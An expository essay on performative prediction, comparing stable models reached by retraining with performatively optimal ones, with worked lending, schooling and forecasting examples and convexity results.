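# "Outside the Echo Chamber": minimizing performative risk instead of retraining to a stable model

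## Predictions that change their own data, and the case for stable models

A bank that scores loan applicants with a predictive model changes how they behave. Once people suspect that open credit lines count against them, some close a few before they apply, and the bank's next batch of data no longer resembles the data it used to train the model. The model also affects defaults directly, because applicants it rates as risky are charged a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Machine learning theorists call such predictions performative, and since 2020 they have studied how to choose a model when the choice itself changes the data.

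Most early work aimed for a model that retraining would leave unchanged. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argued in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this is the wrong target, because such a model can be the worst one available. They proposed instead to minimize a model's loss on the data that results from its deployment.

### Stability and optimality

A model here is a list of numbers θ, for example the weights that a credit score puts on income, age and credit lines. Deploying θ leads to new data with distribution D(θ). The rule D, which assigns a distribution to every model, is called the distribution map. It covers everything that happens between deployment and the next round of data, from gamed applications to changed interest rates. The bank normally does not know D, and it learns about D(θ) by deploying θ and observing the new data.

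Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced this set-up and the vocabulary that goes with it. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a data point z. The performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z ~ D(θ).

The difficulty is that θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. It helps to pull the two apart. Let DPR(φ, θ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ caused (the "decoupled" performative risk), so that PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). Then:

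- θ_PS is performatively stable if DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ) for every θ.
- θ_PO is performatively optimal if DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ, θ) for every θ.

A model θ_PS is stable if no other model does better on the data that deploying θ_PS causes. Optimality instead compares models by how well each does on the data that its own deployment would cause. A model that does badly on the data from θ_PS may do very well on the data from its own deployment, and the test for stability doesn't measure this.

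Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, which can also represent loan repayment. For two groups of applicants, X = +1 and X = −1, the model predicts that an applicant repays with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + 0.12X + 0.25θX. The 0.12X term is a modest real difference between the groups, and the 0.25θX term is self-fulfilling, since a good score brings a cheap loan. Under squared loss, the stable model is θ = 0.16. It predicts that 66% of the X = +1 group will repay, and 66% do. The optimal model is θ = 0.24, which predicts 74% for the same group, though only 68% repay. Retraining on the optimal model's data would correct this error by lowering θ to 0.18. But the optimal model has lower performative risk, 0.2212 against 0.2244, because its exaggerated scores push repayment rates away from 50%, where squared loss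 is high whatever the model predicts.

### Why aim for a stable model

In this example, the stable model's predictions come true once the bank acts on them, unlike the optimal model's. Perdomo and colleagues put this property first when they argued for stability. A lender or school that wants a predicted 66% to mean 66% has good reason to care about it, even if the stable model's loss is slightly higher.

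The original motive for seeking stable models was more practical. When a firm notices a shift in its data, it refits its model, and the new model shifts the data again. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. A stable model ends the cycle because refitting on the data it produces gives the same model back, so the observed data give the firm no reason to change it.

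One can also check whether a model is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is a property of a single model, so testing it means deploying that model, collecting the data, refitting and seeing whether the model changes. Certifying that a model is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. A bank can check stability with the records it already holds, but to certify optimality it would need either a trustworthy theory of how applicants respond or a great many experimental lending policies.

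Finally, firms may reach a stable model by doing what they do anyway. Retraining means fitting a new model to the data caused by the last one, deploying it, and repeating:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes DPR(θ_t, θ).

A stable model is a fixed point of this rule. Whether the rule converges depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance r apart, the distributions they cause differ by at most εr in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upward in θ. When γ is large, the best model for given data changes little when the data change. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point moves by one unit.

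Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever ε < γ/β. If retraining starts from two models a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr, which changes the slope of the expected loss by at most βεr. Because the loss has curvature at least γ, this change moves its minimizer by at most εβr/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, and if this factor is below 1, they converge to a single point at a geometric rate. In the repayment example the factor is 0.25. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.12, 0.15 and 0.1575, and the distance to the stable model at 0.16 falls by three quarters each time.

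The threshold is sharp, because for any γ and β there are problems with ε ≥ γ/β on which retraining never converges. Strong convexity is also needed, since retraining can fail with a merely convex loss however weak the performative effects are. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates and redeploys the model after every data point, also reaches the stable model when ε < γ/β. Its error shrinks at the same 1/k rate (after k steps) as in problems with no performative effects. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is strongly convex and ε is small, which made stability look like an easy way to achieve low risk as well.

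### Where single stable models fail

Two things can go wrong above the threshold. The first is that there may be no stable model. Suppose the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, with squared loss (z − θ)², and the outcome z is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Deploying θ = 0 makes the outcome 1, so retraining moves to θ = 1, which makes the outcome 0 and moves retraining back to θ = 0. The sequence alternates forever, and every model in it has a loss of 1, the worst possible. No θ is stable, because a stable θ would have to equal the outcome it causes, and the only possible outcomes, 0 and 1, each cause the other when deployed as predictions. There is still an optimal model, θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4.

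The problem is the jump at 1/2, which no finite ε allows. Such jumps are common in practice, and any decision that applies a cutoff to a score can cause one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

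The second failure is that a stable model may be too hard to compute. One must exist if ε is finite, the parameters stay within a bounded set and the loss is well behaved. But in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding one is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1. PPAD is a class of problems, including computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. The task is this hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with θ. How far above 1 the ratio must be depends on the desired accuracy. For accuracy a, hardness already holds at a ratio of about 1 + 68a, while an efficient algorithm exists if the excess over 1 is of the order of a⁴ or less. A second theorem, which needs no complexity assumption, covers any method that learns about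 the problem only by querying what retraining would return from a given model. The number of queries such a method needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even at fixed accuracy, so changing the retraining schedule won't help in the worst case.

One natural reply is to raise γ by penalizing large predictions, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the best case for it. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an item x is s(x) + c·f(x), where f is the deployed prediction, c is the strength of the feedback and s is a "stable signal" that the model cannot touch. For a video platform, s might be a video's quality, and f the predicted watch time, which raises actual watch time because the platform promotes videos that score well. Retraining with squared loss and a penalty δ·f(x)² gives

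f_{t+1} = (s + c·f_t)/(1 + δ),

which converges whenever |c| < 1 + δ. However strong the feedback, a large enough penalty tames it. With c = 3 and δ = 6, for example, predictions settle at s/4. They rank the videos correctly by quality, though actual watch time is then 1.75s, seven times the prediction.

Retraining has found a stable point of the penalized loss here. For the plain squared loss at c = 3, the stable model is −s/2, which ranks the videos backwards. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to work out c, and from it the unpenalized stable point, provided that c does not vary. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can destroy the meaningful equilibria. Both positions seem right from the formulas, since the penalty makes retraining converge by changing what it converges to.

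### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo found a more general solution, in which the bank randomizes. For each applicant, it draws a model from a probability distribution over models, called a mixture. The mixture is stable if, on the pooled data that its models cause, no single model would have had a lower average loss than the mixture.

No-regret algorithms produce such mixtures. A no-regret algorithm picks a model each round and then receives a loss. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and this amount grows more slowly than T. Examples include online gradient descent and, for strongly convex losses, retraining on the whole accumulated history rather than on the latest batch. Farina and Perdomo proved that if any such algorithm produces θ_1, …, θ_T, then picking one of these models uniformly at random is stable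 up to an error of regret/T, in expectation over the data. The theorem requires a bounded loss but no assumption about the distribution map.

In round t the bank deploys θ_t and sees a data point z_t from D(θ_t). No-regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who chooses the data after seeing the model, so they hold however applicants respond to it. The algorithm's average loss on the observed points therefore exceeds that of any fixed model by at most regret/T. The loss on each observed point can differ from the average loss over D(θ_t), but given the past, that difference has mean zero in every round, so it adds nothing in expectation. Regret and stability both compare models on fixed data, which is why the proof works and also why it doesn't establish anything about optimality.

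The alternating example shows the effect of randomizing. The first model is θ = 0, and each new model is the average of all outcomes so far. The models are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. Those at 1/2 cause the outcome 1, and those just above it cause the outcome 0. On the pooled data, the best fixed prediction is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, and the mixture's loss also tends to 1/4. The limit is also optimal in this problem, though Farina and Perdomo note that this is not true in general.

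The drawback is the number of deployments required. For a convex loss, the error falls as 1/√T after T deployments, so an accuracy of a takes on the order of 1/a² deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) cut this to roughly d·log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters and an accuracy of one in a thousand, that means about 70 deployments instead of a million, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The reduction matters because a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

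Their algorithm deploys a model, estimates the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses that slope to cut away part of the remaining parameter space. It repeats these steps until little space is left, then computes the weights of the mixture offline. For accuracies finer than about 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. The loss has to be convex, because with the loss 1 − (z − θ)² and data that copy the model, every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

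When performative effects are weak enough that εβ/γ ≤ 1, the bank doesn't need to randomize. It can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single model that is stable to the same accuracy. The mixture must be stable in a slightly stricter sense, but the new algorithm can produce such mixtures. The averaging result holds even at εβ/γ = 1, where plain retraining can cycle forever.

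## How far a stable model can be from the best one

Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber. People in an echo chamber hear their own opinions repeated, which reassures them without showing whether those opinions would hold up elsewhere. Similarly, no other model fits a bank's records better than its stable model, but the bank's own lending shaped those records.

In the repayment example, such a bank would miss a model with a lower loss. On the data that the stable model (θ = 0.16) causes, the stable model's loss is 0.2244 and the optimal model's (θ = 0.24) is 0.2308, so the bank would expect switching to raise its loss by 0.0064. But switching would also change the data, which would lower the optimal model's loss by 0.0096, to 0.2212. Overall, the bank's loss would fall by 0.0096 − 0.0064 = 0.0032.

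The same subtraction works for any stable model. Call the cost of switching on the existing data the misfit, and the saving from the change in data the shift gain:

- misfit = DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PS)
- shift gain = DPR(θ_PS, θ_PO) − PR(θ_PO)

The suboptimality gap, PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO), is the shift gain minus the misfit. A bank can use its records to calculate the misfit of any rival model, but not the shift gain.

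### Retraining to the worst model

Miller and colleagues proved that the gap can be as large as one likes, even when the loss is strongly convex and there is only one stable model. In their example, deploying θ produces the single data point z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθᵀz + (γ/2)‖θ‖².

Substituting εθ for z gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖².

In one dimension, we can think of a positive θ as the effort a shop puts into promoting a product and z as the resulting demand. The shop earns βθz, the effort costs (γ/2)θ², and the loss is cost minus earnings, so a negative loss is a profit. Take γ = β = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ between −10 and 10. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², which is lowest at both ends of this range and highest at 0.

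Retraining treats demand as fixed. For a given z, the loss −θz + θ²/2 is lowest at θ = z, so each round sets θ to the demand that the last model produced, which is three quarters of the previous θ:

| Deployed θ | Resulting data z | Performative risk | Loss of the next model on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | −25 | −28.13 |
| 7.5 | 5.625 | −14.06 | −15.82 |
| 5.625 | 4.219 | −7.91 | −8.90 |

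Each round, the new model beats the old one on the current data, but deploying it raises the performative risk. The models converge to θ = 0, the only stable model, where the risk is 0 and the shop earns nothing. The optimal model, θ = 10, has a shift gain of 75 and a misfit of 50, so the gap in risk between the two is 25. Because of that misfit, the optimal model looks much worse than the stable one on the stable model's data. Widening the range of θ to ±100 raises the gap to 2,500.

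In this example, the convergence condition ε < γ/β becomes ε < 1. Whether θ = 0 is a good model depends on the sign of γ/2 − εβ, which changes at ε = 0.5. Below 0.5, the stable model θ = 0 is the best one available. Between 0.5 and 1, retraining still converges to θ = 0, but it is now the worst model. Even stronger effects can help, because above ε = 1 retraining pushes θ away from 0 until it reaches an end of the range, and both ends are then stable and optimal.

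One might blame the unusual loss function, but ordinary squared error can also produce a large gap. Miller and colleagues give the example of an outcome whose mean does not depend on the forecast θ, but whose standard deviation is εθ. If the mean is 10 and the loss is ½(z − θ)², then

PR(θ) = ½[ε²θ² + (10 − θ)²].

Retraining reaches the stable forecast, θ = 10, in one round from any starting point, because the average outcome is always 10. The optimal forecast is 10/(1 + ε²), which is biased but makes outcomes less volatile. With ε = 1, the optimal forecast is 5 and has a risk of 25, while the stable forecast has a risk of 50. The stable forecast's risk is 1 + ε² times the lowest possible risk, so it is ten times the minimum at ε = 3.

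### When the gap has to be small

Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimal one. Their proof bounds the misfit and the shift gain separately, in terms of the distance r between the two models.

- The misfit is at least γr²/2, because the stable model minimizes the loss on its own data and that loss has curvature at least γ.
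- The shift gain is at most L_zεr, because the two data distributions are at most εr apart.

The gap cannot be negative, so γr²/2 ≤ L_zεr, which rearranges to r ≤ 2L_zε/γ. The same two facts limit the gap itself. Leaving out the misfit gives

PR(θ_PS) − PR(θ_PO) ≤ L_zεr.

Keeping the γr²/2 term bounds the gap by L_zεr − γr²/2, which is at most (L_zε)²/(2γ) for any r. Perdomo and colleagues stated a looser bound that also depends on how fast the loss changes with θ, but the steps of their proof yield these tighter bounds.

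In the promotion example, L_z is 10 because the loss changes by up to 10 when z moves by one unit. With ε = 0.75, the distance bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 = 15. The stable model is at 0 and every model in the range is within 10 of it, so the bound excludes none of them. Widening the range doesn't help, because L_z grows in proportion. The bound L_zεr on the gap is 75, three times the true gap of 25, and subtracting the misfit of 50 makes it exact.

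With ε = 0.01 the bounds become useful. The stable and optimal models must be within 0.2 of each other, on a range 20 wide, and the gap in performative risk can be at most 0.005, though in this example it is zero. The bound on the gap, (L_zε)²/(2γ), falls with the square of ε, so halving the strength of the feedback cuts it to a quarter. The 2020 argument for stability therefore holds up well when the feedback is weak.

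It is hard to know whether one is in this regime. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat convergence and closeness to the optimum as separate questions, and the promotion example shows why. A firm that sees its retraining converge learns only that the effects are weak enough for convergence. To use the bounds, it needs a limit on ε that holds for models it has never deployed, and data from around the stable model can't provide one.

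### Predictions that make themselves true

In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, every model is stable. Each person has a positive feature x, and the model predicts an outcome of θx, with θ ≥ 0. Deploying it makes the outcome y equal to θx times a random draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average outcome is therefore θx, exactly as predicted, and the standard deviation is also θx. With the loss ½(y − θx)², the performative risk is

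PR(θ) = ½θ²E[x²]

Retraining leaves θ unchanged, whatever its starting value, because θx is already the best prediction of y. Yet if x = 1 for everyone, the risk is 50 at θ = 10, 0.5 at θ = 1 and 0 at θ = 0. These figures include a factor of one half that the paper omits. Miller and colleagues see the same mechanism in a student who hears a poor exam forecast, stops studying and gets a poor grade.

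When there are several possible end points, the starting point matters. *Which Echo Chamber?*, by Dong and Ratliff, uses "echo chambers" to mean the regions around local minima of the performative risk, and studies which region a learner ends up in. It simulates a company that hires from two groups of equal ability. One group begins at 30% of applicants. Its share shrinks whenever it makes up less than 30% of hires, and otherwise grows toward 50%. The simulation was run from two initial hiring rules, one favorable to this group and one unfavorable. After 300 rounds, the company had learned to ignore group membership in both runs, so an audit of either final rule would find little wrong with it. But after the unfavorable start, few members of the group were still applying.

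The main principled argument for stability was that a stable model's predictions come true. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) showed that a model can have this property and still have almost the worst possible accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 70% of the cases it rates at 70%, and likewise for other forecasts. Stricter versions also check this within groups of people. Each check uses a function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p, and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x, p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome.

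Perdomo first proved that calibration leads to stability. For yes/no outcomes and squared loss, a forecaster is stable to within 2a against a set of rival models if it passes the checks p − ½ and h(x) − ½ to within an error a, where p is the forecast probability and h is any rival model. This holds because passing means that, on these checks, the outcomes match draws from the forecast probabilities to within a, and no rival can beat the true probabilities under squared loss.

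Perdomo then constructed a calibrated forecaster with very high risk. There are no features, and the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and announces either 0.5 or 0.501. The event then has a probability of 0.51 or 0.491, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.5005. An auditor who checked the two forecasts separately would find each of them off by one percentage point. But any check that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike will pass, to any desired accuracy, if the two forecasts are close enough together.

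This forecaster is calibrated, but its forecast gives the event about an even chance of happening. Its performative risk is therefore about 0.25, close to the highest risk of any single forecast, which is 0.2501 at p = 0.49 or 0.51. Announcing 0 or 1 instead would make the event almost impossible or almost certain, respectively, and cut the risk to 0.01.

The result matters because this kind of calibration can always be achieved. In the same paper, Perdomo proved that standard online algorithms can find such forecasters efficiently, no matter how abruptly outcomes respond to the forecast. The algorithms do this by randomizing over past predictors, much as stable mixtures do. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible in general. Perdomo answers that they are possible, but that forecasters should aim for more than accuracy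 on the data their forecasts produce.

### Steering people into being predictable

The same examples suggest an objection to performative optimality, which is that a model can lower its risk by making people worse off. In the self-fulfilling example, θ = 0 achieves zero risk by forcing every outcome to zero, so if y is income, the optimal model leaves everyone with no income. In Perdomo's construction, the forecasts 0 and 1 are equally good, so if the event is graduation, squared loss doesn't distinguish between a school where 1% of students graduate and one where 99% do. Even in the mild repayment example, the bank gains accuracy partly by making people in the X = −1 group more likely to default. Moving from the stable to the optimal model lowers their repayment rate from 34% to 32%.

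Minimizing performative risk can lead to worse outcomes for the people whose results are forecast. Suppose a school helps students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 30%, and that help raises their actual chance from 20% to 60%. A forecast just under 30% triggers the help, but its expected squared error is 0.33 because most of these students then graduate. A forecast of exactly 30% withholds the help and has an expected squared error of 0.17, the lowest possible, so a school that minimized performative risk under squared loss would leave these students without help.

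In *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this mechanism steering. They split a new model's performative risk into its loss on current data and the change in loss from moving the data. Learning reduces the loss on current data, while steering moves the data to one's advantage. The shift gain defined above is what steering contributes. They also cite a finding by Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt that when people adapt their features to a classifier, performatively optimal rules maximize "social burden" under a broad class of assumptions about behavior. Social burden is roughly the effort or expense that qualified people must bear to be accepted.

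A stable model also influences outcomes, but nobody chooses the direction of that influence. Without any scoring (θ = 0), 38% of the X = −1 group would repay, and the stable model lowers this to 34%. In the self-fulfilling example, a firm that retrains from θ = 0 keeps everyone at zero forever.

Miller and colleagues reply to the objection that the loss should include the outcome one wants. A lender might want accurate predictions and also a low default rate. It can add a penalty (z − z\*)ᵀQ(z − z\*), where z\* is the target for the data and Q sets how much each kind of deviation matters. In the self-fulfilling example with x = 1, let the target income be 10 and the penalty ½(y − 10)². The expected penalty is ½[θ² + (θ − 10)²], since both the spread and the mean of y depend on θ. The performative risk becomes

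θ² + ½(θ − 10)²,

and the optimum moves from 0 to 10/3.

Such a penalty has no effect on retraining, because it depends only on the data, which are already fixed when a new model is fitted. On the data caused by θ = 1, for instance, the penalty averages 41 for every candidate model. Adding 41 to every candidate's score doesn't change which one is lowest, so retraining follows the same path and the stable models are the same as before. A lender that wants fewer defaults can add a penalty for them to its loss and retrain for years, but the penalty won't change the models it gets. This seems to me the strongest point in the paper's favor, because it applies however weak the performative effects are.

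The form of the penalty also matters. Increasing the weight on the quadratic penalty never moves the optimum past θ = 5, because the penalty also increases with the spread of incomes, which grows with θ. Subtracting 10y from the loss, which rewards higher incomes regardless of their spread, puts the optimum at θ = 10.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) contrasts squared error, which ignores how good the outcomes are, with the loss 1 − y, which depends only on the outcome y. Under 1 − y, the school in the example above would help its students, since its expected loss is 0.4 with help and 0.8 without. Every model is stable under this loss, because all models score the same on any fixed data.

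Kim and Perdomo also object to fixing one loss before training, since people may reasonably disagree about how to weigh accuracy against outcomes. They propose learning a "performative omnipredictor", a model that predicts each person's chance of the outcome under each possible decision. A school could use it to derive a near-optimal decision rule for any loss in a large collection, including conflicting losses. They proved that such predictors exist and can be fairly simple even when the true response is very complex. The method needs data from randomly assigned decisions, and it assumes that a decision affects only the person's outcome and not their features, which rules out applicants who game their scores.

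This helps only if whoever deploys the model wants the better outcome. If a platform puts its own revenue into the loss, minimizing performative risk will steer people toward whatever raises that revenue. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this danger to market power. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data with the actions available to it. In a simple economic model, this power is greatest for a monopoly, falls when people have outside options, and vanishes when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

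A firm's performative power P also limits the suboptimality gap. Replacing a stable model with the optimal one moves people's data by at most P, so the shift gain, and therefore the gap, is at most L_z·P. A firm can gain a lot by optimizing only if it has a lot of power over the people it makes predictions about, which is also when those people are least able to avoid the effects of a badly chosen loss function.

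## When the performative risk is convex

A firm that wants the optimal model has to search for it, and each measurement of the performative risk requires deploying a model. In practice, the firm will try small changes to its current model and keep those that lower the risk. If the performative risk is convex, this approach can find the optimum, because a model that no small change improves is the best one available. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only in the convex case, and that convexity is a much stronger assumption than a smooth distribution map.

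Without convexity the search can go badly wrong. Suppose the self-fulfilling term in the repayment example is 0.75θX instead of 0.25θX, with θ between −0.5 and 0.5. The performative risk becomes

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 0.24θ − 0.5θ²,

which peaks at θ = −0.24. A search that starts at −0.3 heads down the wrong side and stops at −0.5. There the bank predicts that nobody in the X = +1 group will repay and everybody in the other group will, and its risk is 0.245. The optimal model, at the other end of the range, has a risk of 0.005. Plain retraining would have converged to θ = 0.48, with a risk of about 0.02, so this bank would have done far better not to look for the optimum at all.

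The squared loss in this example is strongly convex in θ on any fixed data, but that doesn't carry over to the performative risk, because θ also changes the data.

### Half the retraining threshold

Recall that DPR(φ, θ) is the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ caused, and that PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ). A convex loss makes DPR convex in θ, the model being scored. Miller and colleagues add a condition that makes it convex in φ, the deployed model. They call it mixture dominance. For any models φ, φ′ and θ, and any weight w between 0 and 1, it requires

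DPR(wφ + (1 − w)φ′, θ) ≤ w·DPR(φ, θ) + (1 − w)·DPR(φ′, θ).

Suppose one bank uses φ in some branches and φ′ in the rest, while a second bank uses the weighted average of the two models in every branch. Mixture dominance means that, for any fixed model, the first bank's pooled data are at least as hard to predict as the second bank's.

Convexity in each argument separately still isn't enough. The function −φθ is a straight line in φ and a straight line in θ, but setting the two equal gives −θ², which is concave. What matters is how the two arguments interact, and the sensitivity ε limits that. Suppose everything is smooth, and move θ along a straight line. Since θ fills both places in DPR, the curvature of the performative risk has three parts:

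- The curvature in the scored model is at least γ, by strong convexity of the loss.
- The curvature in the deployed model is at least 0, by mixture dominance.
- The cross term, which counts twice, is the rate at which the slope in the scored model changes as the deployed model moves. Moving the deployed model by r moves the data by at most εr, which changes that slope by at most βεr, so the cross term is at least −εβ.

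The total is at least γ − 2εβ, so the performative risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β). This is the paper's main theorem on convexity.

The convexity threshold, γ/(2β), is half the threshold for retraining to converge, γ/β. Convexity requires γ to exceed twice the cross term εβ, whereas retraining only requires γ to exceed εβ. The repayment example has γ = 2. With the original coefficient of 0.25, εβ is 0.5 and the performative risk has a curvature of exactly 2 − 1 = 1. With a coefficient of 0.75, εβ is 1.5 and the curvature is 2 − 3 = −1, so the performative risk is no longer convex, although retraining still converges.

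In their introduction, Miller and colleagues summarize the theorem as guaranteeing convexity "if and only if" ε ≤ γ/(2β). The "only if" means that no larger threshold would guarantee convexity for every problem, because the promotion example turns concave as soon as ε passes γ/(2β). Many individual problems stay convex far above that threshold.

The threshold is also higher when a share α of the data doesn't react to the model. Lee and Zrnic proved in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) that the performative risk is then convex up to ε = γ/(2(1 − α)β). If half of a lender's applicants ignore its model, the other half can be twice as sensitive to it as the original threshold allows. This follows from the original theorem because the fixed data lowers the overall sensitivity to (1 − α)ε, and it still requires mixture dominance. The threshold for retraining rises by the same factor, so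 convexity remains the harder condition to meet.

### Data that move linearly

Many models of performative effects assume that the data respond linearly to θ. In a location family, deploying θ adds a shift Mθ to every data point, where M is a fixed matrix. A location-scale family also lets the spread change linearly:

z = (S₀ + S(θ))z₀ + m₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ is random noise with mean zero that doesn't depend on the model, S₀ and m₀ are constants, and S(θ) is linear in θ.

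These families satisfy mixture dominance whenever the loss is convex in the data. For a fixed noise value z₀, the data point produced by an average of two models is the average of the points produced by each, and a convex loss at an average is at most the average of the losses. This inequality still holds after averaging over the noise. Mixture dominance can also hold when the data points are not linear in θ. A yes/no outcome whose probability is linear in θ, as in the repayment example, satisfies the condition with equality for any loss.

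For location-scale families Miller and colleagues prove a second theorem, which can do without a limit on ε. It assumes that the loss also curves upward in the data, with curvature at least γ_z. Suppose that a unit change in θ moves the data by a distance s. The curvature in the deployed model is then at least γ_z·s², where the first theorem could only count on 0, and the total is at least

γ − 2βs + γ_z·s².

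The harmful cross term grows in proportion to s, but the helpful last term grows with its square, so strong effects can be safer than moderate ones. The theorem puts a lower bound on the curvature of the performative risk, equal to the larger of two quantities:

- γ − β²/γ_z. This is the lowest value that the expression above takes for any s. If it is at least zero, the performative risk is convex however strongly the data respond.
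- γ − 2εβ + γ_z(σ_M² + σ_S²). Here σ_M is the least that a unit change in θ can shift the data's location, and σ_S is the corresponding figure for their spread. This always matches or improves on the first theorem, and it improves on it when every change to the model moves the data.

In the paper's election example, a forecaster predicts the margin of victory from features x, such as past polls, and a forecast of a large margin dissuades some people from voting. The actual margin is g(x) + Mθ plus noise, where g can be any function. For given x and noise, the forecast error is linear in θ, so its square and absolute value are convex in θ. The performative risk under either loss is therefore convex for any M.

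In the simplest case, the forecast is a single number θ and the actual margin is 10 − 3θ plus noise, so each predicted point lowers the leader's margin by three points. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 10, then −20, then 70, and does not converge. The performative risk is ½(10 − 4θ)² plus a constant, and a local search easily finds its minimum at θ = 2.5. The risk has curvature 16, but the first theorem guarantees only that the curvature is at least −5, and the second that it is at least 4, because neither accounts for the direction in which the data move.

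In this case the optimal forecast of 2.5 also comes true, so it is stable, but retraining can't reach it. The optimal forecast is stable in the general election example too, under squared loss, if the forecast includes an intercept. A stable forecast's errors then average to zero, so steering every outcome by the same small amount doesn't change the squared loss to first order. Since the performative risk is convex, a stable forecast is therefore optimal.

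Other convex problems have a large gap between the stable model and the optimal one. In the earlier example where the forecast affects only the volatility of the outcome, the performative risk has a curvature of 1 + ε², so it is convex for every ε, which makes the optimum easier to find. But the stable forecast has twice the risk of the optimal one at ε = 1, and its risk is still 25% above the minimum at ε = 0.5, the largest value the first theorem allows.

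The linear structure also makes it easier to add the outcome penalties discussed in the previous section. In a location-scale family, the expected value of any convex function of the data is convex in θ, so the problem stays convex when a lender adds a convex penalty for defaults or a linear reward for higher incomes.

*Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) generalizes the election result. Its theorem requires the loss to be jointly convex, meaning convex in the data point and the model together, and each data point to be a linear function of the deployed model plus a constant. DPR is then jointly convex too, which makes the performative risk convex however strongly the model affects the data. The theorem doesn't require strong convexity, so it also covers the absolute loss.

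### Checking the assumptions

A bank could refute mixture dominance by deploying two models and their average. It can score every other model on the three resulting data sets without deploying it, and a single violation shows that the condition fails. Confirming the condition is much harder because it has to hold for every pair of models the bank might deploy.

It is also more demanding than it looks. Take a yes/no outcome and a single forecast under squared loss, and let p(φ) be the event's probability when the forecast is φ. Then

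DPR(φ, θ) = p(φ)(1 − 2θ) + θ².

For θ below ½, this is convex in φ only if p is convex, and for θ above ½, only if p is concave. If forecasts on both sides of ½ are possible, p must therefore be a straight line. A response that levels off as forecasts become extreme, as most human responses probably do, violates mixture dominance. The performative risk may still be convex, but the theorem can't be used to prove it.

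The bank's best evidence is therefore likely to be a theory of how applicants behave. Suppose an applicant with features x₀ can change them to x, gaining the resulting score θᵀx at a cost of ‖x − x₀‖²/(2a). The applicant's best choice is x₀ + aθ, so the distribution of features is a location family. Lee and Zrnic use a version of this model, in which some features such as age can't change, to simulate credit scoring with data on 30,000 people. The linear response depends on the quadratic cost. The response is no longer linear if applicants face a fixed cost for any change, or can only improve a feature up to some maximum. Lee and Zrnic describe their assumptions on the loss and the distribution map as "still fairly restrictive".

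Cutoffs are a more basic problem, because both of Miller and colleagues' theorems need a finite ε. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin's public schools as a real case in which outcomes jump at a cutoff, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used the cutoff to estimate how placing students in the high-risk group affected their chance of graduating on time. It found a 5% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the data are consistent with no jump.

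Even if crossing the cutoff causes a real jump for each student, the data as a whole need not jump. If students' scores are spread smoothly, a small change in θ moves only a few of them across the cutoff, and ε can be finite. This can fail when many students share a score. The Wisconsin study proposes choosing whom to help from the characteristics of schools and districts alone, and argues that this would work as well as using individual scores. Under such a rule, a tiny change in the model could move a whole school across the cutoff.

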